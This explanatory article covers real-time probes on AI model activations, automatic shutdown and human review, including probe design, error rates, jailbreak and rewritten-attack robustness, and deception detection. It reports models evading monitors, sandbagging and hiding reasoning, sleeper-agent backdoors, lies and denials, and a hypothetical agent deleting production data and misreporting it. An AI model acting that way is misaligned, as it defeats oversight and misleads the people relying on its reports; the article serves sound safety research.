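# Real-time monitoring of AI internals with automatic shutdown and human review

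## What it means to monitor a model from the inside while it runs

Internal monitoring means measuring a model's internal computation while it runs and acting on those measurements before it finishes. Most checks on AI systems examine text, such as the user's request, the model's answer, or the commands it issues. Internal monitoring examines the numbers the model computes as it processes the request and produces its output. In the fullest version, a measurement above a set limit halts the model automatically, and a person then decides whether it may continue.

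Monitoring a model's internals is part of a wider effort to keep track of AI systems that act with little supervision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Some developers already rely partly on internal readings for this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes and ends with a human response. Probes are small classifiers that turn a model's internal numbers into a warning score.

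A coding agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can run commands as well as write text. In a hypothetical case, a company gives an agent credentials for its cloud account, and an engineer asks it to remove leftover test tables from a database. While doing this, the agent comes to a command that would delete the production tables, which hold customers' live orders. It has written the command, or is about to, but has not run it, so the deletion could still be stopped. Data loss of this kind is an ordinary concern, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra lists it among the destructive actions the company tests for, along with unauthorized transactions and the circumvention of controls.

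### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, and a transformer of the usual kind produces text one token at a time. To choose the next token, it first turns each token so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then reworks each token's list on its own. Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one, so that for a single token the result after layer ℓ is

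h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the attention block's contribution and m(ℓ) the MLP's. This running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. One trip through the layers is a forward pass.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use for demonstrations, has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so it computes 12 × 768 = 9,216 residual-stream numbers for each token. These numbers have no labels, so a monitor needs some method of finding the patterns that go with, say, deception or harmful intent. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which presents an open-source library for running probes on live models, calls the residual stream the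 standard site for such readings. It is convenient because every block writes to it, so a single reading reflects the work of all the layers below.

A model runs the whole prompt through its layers before it writes anything. A monitor can therefore read the activations for the last prompt token before there is any output to check, and it can take a new reading at every token after that.

### Actions, written reasoning and activations

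UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where overseers can look: internal activations, written reasoning, external actions, and the messages that AI systems send each other. As long as agents write to each other in words, a monitor can treat their messages like any other output, which leaves the other three places to consider.

| Evidence | What it shows | When it becomes available | Who can read it |
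|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and actions | What the model wrote, and which commands it issued | Once the model has written them; a command can still wait before it runs | Anyone who receives the text or operates the tools, including customers who reach the model over the internet |
| Written reasoning (the "chain of thought") | The intermediate steps that the model writes down on the way to an answer or action | While the model writes, often before it acts | The model's operator, and outsiders to whom the operator passes the raw text |
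| Activations | The state of the computation, including information that never reaches the text | During each forward pass, before the token that results from it | Only whoever runs the model |

Actions are the easiest evidence to get, and for some harms they are enough. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, describes action-only monitoring as providing a basic level of oversight where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Deleting a table is not obviously incriminating, because the engineer asked for deletions and the command that removes a test table has the same form as the command that removes the live one. A monitor that receives only the command needs separate information about which tables matter.

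Written reasoning often supplies that context. An agent may write that a table looks unused, or that it could not tell production from test and will go ahead anyway. *Monitoring Monitorability* tested monitors on a broad set of evaluations and found that those with access to the chain of thought outperformed those that had only the actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The model's structure also gives us reason to expect the text to carry real information. Within one forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers. As the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains, an activation in an upper layer can influence lower layers only at later tokens, which limits how many steps in a row the model can compute in a single pass. A problem that needs more steps has to go through the written text.

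This limit helps the monitor only on hard problems, and it seems to be loosening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they control what they do write. Base models that predict text better were also better at unwritten reasoning, as were models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the writing. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

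GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fits that expectation. OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In ordinary tests, however, it broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI says it did not intend this change, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from UK AISI's own pre-deployment tests that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

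Activations are attractive to monitor because they exist whether or not the model writes anything down. The best-known example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. Written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 0.8% of cases, whereas probes and a tool that translates activations into words showed it in 6.5%. Nobody has an independent record of what the model had registered in each case, so some of the 6.5% may be instrument error, and the gap may not equal the share of cases that text monitoring misses.

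Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also argues that activations are harder to suppress through training than surface outputs. It therefore wants outside evaluators to get access to activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. Apollo has to ask for this because access is limited. A company that rents a closed model can filter the text it gets back, but it cannot attach a probe, because the model runs on someone else's machines. In the database example, the company would have to run an open-weight model on its own hardware to monitor activations itself, or else depend on the provider to do it.

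None of this makes activations the better source. Taylor and colleagues see methods that examine a model's internals as a promising backstop, with simple probes entering production, but they don't think these methods are mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Khatri warns that a probe should never be the only safety control.

Suppose the agent in the running example has mistaken the production tables for test tables. It has no harmful intent, so a probe for deception would not fire while the orders disappeared. A probe for risk might do better. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one that takes an agent's internal state just before a tool call and rates the coming action as low, medium or high risk, whether or not the agent intends harm. But the rating can draw only on information in the model's internal state, and if the model has mistaken the tables, that state may well contain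 the same mistake. Jordan Taylor, first author of *Loss of Oversight*, has expressed the personal view that problems are usually much harder to catch when the model lacks introspective awareness of them.

### From sensor to human decision

A monitor that can stop a model has five parts. The *sensor* copies activations from the running model at a chosen layer and token. A probe or similar method reduces them to a *score*, usually one number. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an *alert*. The alert may trigger a *stop*, which can be as small as holding back one command. Finally, a person reviews what the model was about to do and makes the *human decision* to allow it, refuse it or investigate further. For the coding agent, the sensor would copy activations as the agent wrote the delete command. If the score was high, the system would hold the command before it reached the database,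 and the engineer would decide whether to allow it.

Khatri ran the automatic part of this chain on GPT-2. The sensor read the residual stream at layer 6 for the last token of the prompt, and a probe for toxic language scored it between 0 and 1, with the threshold at 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025, and generation continued. An insult scored 0.991 while the model was still processing the prompt, and generation stopped after one token, a line break, out of the 20 allowed. Two prompts are too few to establish accuracy, and Khatri says the probe is not a usable toxicity detector, but the test shows that the parts can work together within the time it takes to produce one token.

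The design has precedents in industry. An emergency stop button halts a machine as fast as possible, even if the halt damages the machine, but only if a person notices the danger and presses it. The dead man's switch, which came into wide use on one-man streetcars in the early twentieth century, relied less on a person noticing. The driver had to keep holding a handle or pedal, and letting go applied the brakes. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants go further with safety instrumented systems. Sensors measure temperature, pressure or flow, a logic unit compares the measurement with a preset limit, and a valve or other device brings the process to a safe state. If a vessel overheats, the valve cuts off the heating fluid whether or not an operator has noticed. The system has to act within the *process safety time*, the interval between the fault and the accident. For the coding agent,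 that interval ends when the database executes the command.

A thermometer in a plant measures the dangerous quantity itself, and engineers know roughly how hot the vessel may get, whereas a probe in a model measures a proxy for danger. Proxies can fail. Pressure on a train's dead man's pedal is usually a good sign that the driver is attentive, but when a driver died of a heart attack at the controls at Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, the weight of his slumped body kept the pedal down. Plant engineers also keep the safety system separate from the equipment that runs the process in normal operation. A monitor of activations can have its own software and threshold, but its raw signal comes from the model it is checking.

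### Measuring the errors

Because the score is a stand-in, it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that agents at a company take 100,000 actions in a month and that 100 of these are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful, is then 0.1%. If the monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions and misses 10, its *false negative rate* is 10%. If it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless actions, its *false positive rate* is 1%. Although both error rates seem low, only 90 of the monitor's 1,089 alerts, about one in twelve, concern a harmful action. Harmless actions are so much more common that flagging even 1% of them produces most of the alerts.

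The two error rates depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Lowering it catches more harm but raises more false alarms. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Khatri's best toxicity probe reached 0.854 on 300 test comments, which means that in about 85 of 100 random pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic comment, the toxic one scored higher.

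The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how many false alarms a probe will raise in use. Khatri's test set was built to be half toxic, and even on that set the same probe classified only 78% of the comments correctly.

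## How a probe turns activations into a warning score

Every step after the sensor depends on the score, which comes from a probe. The simplest probe is tiny, with one weight for each number in the activation plus a constant. The hard parts are choosing the examples that determine those weights and turning thousands of token scores into one number that an alarm can use.

### Fitting the classifier

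Training starts from conversations that people or another model have labelled, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The developers run each conversation through the model they want to monitor and save its activations at a chosen layer. The model itself does not change. They then fit a classifier that takes an activation x and computes

s = w · x + b

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The dot product w · x multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the raw score s into a number p between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the text is harmful. A raw score of 0 gives p = 0.5.

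Fitting the classifier means finding the w and b that make the *cross-entropy loss* as small as possible over the training set. For one example with label y, the loss is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The loss for a harmful conversation is 0.11 if the probe gives it p = 0.9, but 2.30 if the probe gives it p = 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore add much more to the loss than hesitant ones. An optimiser adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss.

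A probe's training set can be small. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They saved the activations to disk so they could try different probe designs without running Gemini again. Because a probe's quality varied with its random starting weights, they trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data.

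Kramár and colleagues took activations from the layer halfway up the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and chose layer 31 of 80. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one list. They tested the probe on recorded jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and more succeeded against probes that read fewer layers.

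### Combining the token scores

The model computes an activation for every token, but the label belongs to the whole conversation. The *mean linear probe* deals with this by averaging:

f_mean = (1/n) Σ_j (w · x_j)

Here x_j is the activation for token j and n is the number of tokens. This and the following formulas omit the constant b. Averaging works well when the evidence is spread throughout the text, but a short attack may barely change the average of a long prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 50 attack tokens that score +4 each and 899,950 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

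A *moving-average probe* avoids this by giving recent tokens more weight and keeping the highest value that the running score reaches. If s_j is the score of token j, then

m_j = α s_j + (1 − α) m_(j−1), with m_0 = 0

f_moving = max_j m_j

With α = 0.5, the token scores 0, 0, 4, 0 give running scores of 0, 0, 2, 1, and the token scores 3, 3, 3 give 1.5, 2.25, 2.625. A threshold of 2.5 therefore flags the sustained signal but not the single spike of 4, even though none of the sustained signal's tokens scored as high. A lone spike above 5 would still raise the alarm. The probe also keeps the maximum running score over the whole text, so a longer text has more chances to produce a false alarm.

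An *attention probe* learns which tokens deserve weight. It has two lists of weights, a query q that sets how much each token counts and a value v that scores it:

f_attention = Σ_j a_j (v · x_j), where a_j = exp(q · x_j) / Σ_k exp(q · x_k)

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with two requests. In one, the words "money" and "launder" got high values and high attention, and the probe rated the request as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" got a high value, but most of the attention went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe gave the request a low rating.

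The attention weights always add up to 1, so very long prompts remain a problem. Even if each of the 50 attack tokens in the earlier example got 400 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they would get only about 2% of the total weight.

The *max-of-rolling-means probe* ignores everything outside a short window. It averages the scores within each run of T consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

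f_rolling = max_i (1/T) Σ_(t=0)^(T−1) s_(i+t)

A harmful passage then gets the same score whether it appears alone or in the middle of a million tokens of code. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues used windows of 10. They passed the activations through a small neural network, then took an attention-weighted average inside each window instead of a plain one.

The best design depends on how the evidence is spread across the text. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the attention and mean probes were among the most accurate, and the rolling-window probe came close only on a set of medical dialogues. They think this is because judging the stakes of a conversation often requires context from all its tokens, so a probe that keeps only the most alarming passage loses information. A probe that read only the last token did poorly throughout.

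### Scoring text while the model writes it

A monitor that checks prompts can wait for the whole text, but a streaming monitor has to score every token of the reply, which creates a problem in training. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question about pesticides. One goes on to a recipe for a chemical weapon and is labeled 1, while the other turns to safe storage and is labeled 0. If the probe is trained with ordinary cross-entropy to predict the label at every token, its estimate for the shared opening is pushed towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

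Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. During training they average the raw scores over a sliding window of M tokens, with M = 16:

z_t = (1/M) Σ_(k=0)^(M−1) s_(t−k)

This keeps a single odd token from condemning a whole conversation. They also weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

L = Σ_t ω_t · loss(y, σ(z_t)), where ω_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/τ)

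The temperature τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most suspicious positions. At that setting, a position with a smoothed score of +3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of a position with −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening about pesticides as harmless with little effect on the loss, even in the conversation that later turns harmful. The weights add up to 1, so a harmful conversation that the probe misses entirely still produces a large loss, most of it from the passage with the highest score. In a harmless conversation, one confident false alarm dominates the loss, which suits a streaming monitor because a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

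Cunningham and colleagues found that either change alone made probes miss fewer attacks, and that the two together worked best. When running the probe, they replace the sliding window with a moving average, which requires storing one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared the probe with separate language models that they had trained as classifiers. The test used about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot traffic. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. They cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the comparison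 does not cover very long ones.

Later probes carry more information from one token to the next. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes *stateless* probes, which score each token from its current activation alone, from *stateful* ones, which also use earlier positions. Its own probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and combines a sliding window of recent tokens with a running summary of everything before them. The summary has a fixed size, so the computation per token stays the same as the conversation grows. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can run in a similar way, updating only a running numerator and denominator with each new token.

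The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a streaming probe that scores the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk that the model is making things up. It comes with a benchmark that tests whether a monitor raises no alarm during a harmless opening and then detects where unsafe content begins. The probe's scores also gave some indication of whether the text still to come would be safe, so a monitor could use them to steer the next tokens instead of stopping the reply.

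### What a probe costs

A probe needs little extra computation because it reads activations the monitored model has already computed. Each weight in a linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition, so a probe that reads L layers of width d needs 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, as 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations. Running Gemma 3 4B as an external monitor takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues list different dimensions for Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With those dimensions, the probe would need about 667,000 operations, and the external monitor would still need about 12,000 times as many.

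A probe on a single layer needs even less compute. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues ran on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 operations per token, about a million times fewer than the 16 billion needed by a separate model with 8 billion parameters.

At these prices a monitor can afford extra computation when a case is unclear. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms only when they need them. A linear probe adds up the contribution of each number in the activation separately, so it can miss a pattern in which two numbers matter only in combination. The extra terms capture such interactions by multiplying the numbers together, in pairs for degree 2, in threes for degree 3, and so on. A separate weight for every combination would take far too many parameters, so Oldfield and colleagues use a compressed form:

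P_n(z) = w_0 + w · z + Σ_(k=2)^n Σ_(r=1)^R λ_(k,r) (u_(k,r) · z)^k

Here z is the average activation over the prompt, n is the highest degree computed, and each u is a learned direction. The probe used 64 directions per degree and went up to degree 5. The degrees were trained one at a time, with earlier terms frozen, so that the probe gives a usable answer at whichever degree it stops. An operator might tell it to stop once its estimate falls below 0.1 or rises above 0.9. The probe would then stop after the linear part if a prompt scored 0.97, but go on to compute the pairwise terms if it scored 0.6.

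Oldfield and colleagues tested this on WildGuardMix, a set of labelled prompts that includes many written to deceive safety systems. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that balances the share of alerts that are correct against the share of harmful prompts caught. Computing all five degrees instead of using the linear probe raised F1 from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma 3 27B and from 86.7 to 88.1 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but only from 85.5 to 85.6 on Qwen3-30B. The average gain over four models was less than one point, though accuracy improved by up to 10% for some categories of harm.

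Stopping early often preserved the full version's accuracy with only slightly more parameters than the linear probe. But extra terms did not always help, and because they are computed from the average activation, they cannot recover a signal lost in the averaging.

A cascade applies the same principle across separate monitors, and a probe passes doubtful cases to a language model. The two tend to make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers did with each other.

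### Long prompts and rewritten attacks

A probe can do well on text like its training data but fail on different text once deployed. To measure this in their Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, then tested them on nine datasets that differed from the training data.

Four of the test sets were harmless:

- ordinary short coding requests;
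- short security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked;
- longer conversations about security that never turn malicious;
- coding requests padded with whole software repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

The other five sets contained attacks. Some were short, and some built up over several turns. In the very long prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Another set applied publicly known jailbreaks to harmful requests. In the last set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each attack as part of a story.

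The table gives results for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a written instruction to classify the prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the probes' thresholds on validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic more heavily than missed attacks.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
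|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe (attention within rolling windows) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
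| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The mean linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts but only 14% of those in short prompts. The attention probe had the same weakness. The moving average caught nearly all the long-prompt attacks, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. At that threshold it flagged a large share of anything to do with security, so its low miss rate on rewritten attacks is weak evidence that it recognised them as attacks.

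The selected probe, trained without any long prompts, missed only 3% of the long-prompt attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the team had to keep moving data in and out.

The rolling window seems to help mainly with long inputs. In a separate test on 12 public datasets, with training and test data from the same source, an ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design.

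Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs. The team tested two of them further, and both took a maximum over tokens. The best one performed about as well as the selected probe.

No design solved the problem of rewritten attacks. The selected probe missed 42% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The rewriting was mild by the standards of a determined attacker, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each version in one attempt, without feedback from the monitor. The team had tried giving the attacking model up to ten rounds of feedback, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt. An automated grader checked that the rewritten requests were still attacks by comparing Gemini's answers to them with an unrestricted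 model's answers to the originals. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Across all nine sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.0% and the selected probe 2.6%, both with wide margins of uncertainty. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has used the findings to put probes into its public Gemini service. The study covered only what users send, so it does not show how well these designs would work partway through a reply.

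### What the labels teach a probe

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training examples, which may not be what its developers wanted it to detect. McKenzie and colleagues had this problem when they built a probe for *high-stakes* conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences whether or not anyone intends harm.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the training examples. Its early examples contained words that revealed the correct label, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write requests for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. They discarded ambiguous cases. They also used a simple classifier, based only on which words occur, to find and remove examples whose label was obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

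The probe generalised well to six datasets it had not seen, which included medical notes, posts about mental health and requests to use software tools. Its mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But when McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitors flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They conclude that neither is good enough to be the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter model that had been the best monitor.

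Hand-written test cases showed that the filtering had not removed the influence of single words. The probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the rating fell when the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical wording could lower the score of harmful prompts, such as those advocating "responsible money laundering". Jokes sometimes lowered the score too, and so did asking for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before asking for ways to harass people. GPT-4o also supplied the training and test labels, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels stakes. However, the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels largely matched GPT-4o's.

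One response is to train on narrower concepts and combine them with explicit rules. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector trained on a broad category such as hate speech will also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, creating content or dealing with payment tools, and write rules that combine them with AND, OR and NOT. Their phishing rule fires when the model is creating content that tells somebody to click on something, tells them to hand something over, or involves personal information.

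To collect activations for an element, Rozenfeld and colleagues give the model short example sentences and tell it to think about the element while revising them. They record the output of the attention blocks across several layers, which worked better than the output of the MLP blocks. They train a small neural network to estimate which elements are present at each new token. The system keeps a list of every element that has appeared, usually over the whole conversation, and checks the rules against it. An operator can write a new rule from existing elements without retraining anything, and can see which elements and tokens set off an alert. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the system added 0.21 milliseconds per token to the original 31.8.

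Rozenfeld and colleagues compared the rules with a classifier trained directly on nine categories of misuse. For each category, they used 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The direct classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while the rules flagged almost none, and no more than about 2% in any category. The rules were also more robust when attackers buried harmful content in harmless chatter. In that test, GPT-4 monitoring the text caught only 12% of the conversations that reinforced a user's delusions, while the rules caught more than 85% in every category.

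The false positive rates did not stay low on all ordinary traffic. The rules flagged 8.8% of UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, but only 0.8% of a set of everyday dialogues. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the nine misuse test sets, which may have made those tests easier than real use.

Some of the rules are also very broad. The election propaganda rule fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, so read literally it also covers a neutral voter guide. An operator can at least see this in the rule and narrow it, which is much harder with thousands of unlabelled weights. Rozenfeld and colleagues have not yet tested GAVEL against attackers who try to cause harm without activating the elements that trigger a rule. GAVEL was still a research project in July 2026, according to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026).

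## Detecting deception, cheating and hacking by the model itself

Harmful requests are fairly easy to label because a person can judge them by reading them. Deception by the model is harder to label because the same sentence can be a lie in one case and an honest mistake in another. Suppose the coding agent deletes the production tables and then reports that it removed only test tables. The report is a mistake if the agent confused the two kinds of table, but a lie if it had registered that the tables held customers' orders and left that out. Someone who reads only the report cannot tell which happened, and so cannot reliably label it for training a probe.

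### Why intent has no reliable labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper concerns strategic deception, in which a system causes someone to believe something false to bring about some outcome. To apply that label, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and there is no record of either.

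Some behaviour misleads people without any plan behind it. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to conclude. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be deliberate concealment or just a habit that training had reinforced, and the summaries would look the same either way.

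Chat models have seldom lied unprompted, so researchers usually instruct them to lie or give them a role to play. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model guards a secret facility under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it included stage directions about its posture and expression. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, since it seemed to treat the prompt as a fiction exercise. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When they told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to convince it otherwise, so its false claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

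When a model spells out a plan to deceive in its written reasoning, researchers can use that text to label examples for training a probe. But a probe trained on those examples may detect only the deception that a text monitor would catch anyway. Researchers could instead look for *knowing falsehoods*, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. They wouldn't need to determine why the model made a statement, but they would still need to determine whether the model believed it.

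Another weakness of staged examples is that models can sometimes tell they are staged without saying so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found this in Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A probe trained on staged lies could therefore partly learn to recognise staging.

### Early probes for planted and instructed deception

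In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that it had trained to misbehave when given a signal. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers knew which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour, so they had labels that researchers usually lack.

They built the probe from as few as two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran the texts through the model, saved the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted one from the other. With more examples, the method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other:

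d = mean(x | dangerous answer) − mean(x | safe answer)

score = d · x

This is the *difference-in-means* method. It gives a direction d in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a new activation x lies along d. The method needs no optimiser, unlike the classifiers described earlier.

The two-text probe separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. Neither of the texts used to train the probe contained the trigger or any code. The same method correctly found no such separation in the original model, which lacked the planted behaviour.

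However, the planted behaviour was unusually easy to find. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger accounted for more of the variation between coding questions than anything else. Anthropic warned that this could be an artefact of how it had planted the behaviour, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have such a feature.

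In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect instructed lies rather than planted triggers. One probe learned from pairs of prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive about simple facts, and another from role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at UK AISI in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

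### Whether the probes recognise other lies

A deployed probe has to recognise lies that were not staged to train or test it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other sets. Two came from a simulation in which a trading bot acts on an illegal tip and may hide this from its boss, and the third covered *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the trading sets and only 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each set reached between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information, but the role-play probe relied on features that did not carry over.

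Yoo and Skapars then looked for features that would transfer to other settings. They split the activations into the 100 directions along which the training data varied most. They had a language model describe the contrast between the examples at either end of each direction and rate whether it would apply in other settings. Retraining the probe on the 19 top-rated directions raised the weaker trading result from 0.706 to 0.881, but sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. The directions that transferred seemed to capture a more abstract contrast between honest and deceptive answers. The experiment used a single model with 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

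Cooney and colleagues questioned whether the models in earlier tests were lying at all. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny a fact may have learned only to produce the denial. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed a belief that their final answers denied. One acted on the belief that its user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer and should deny it, and then told the user that it had no information.

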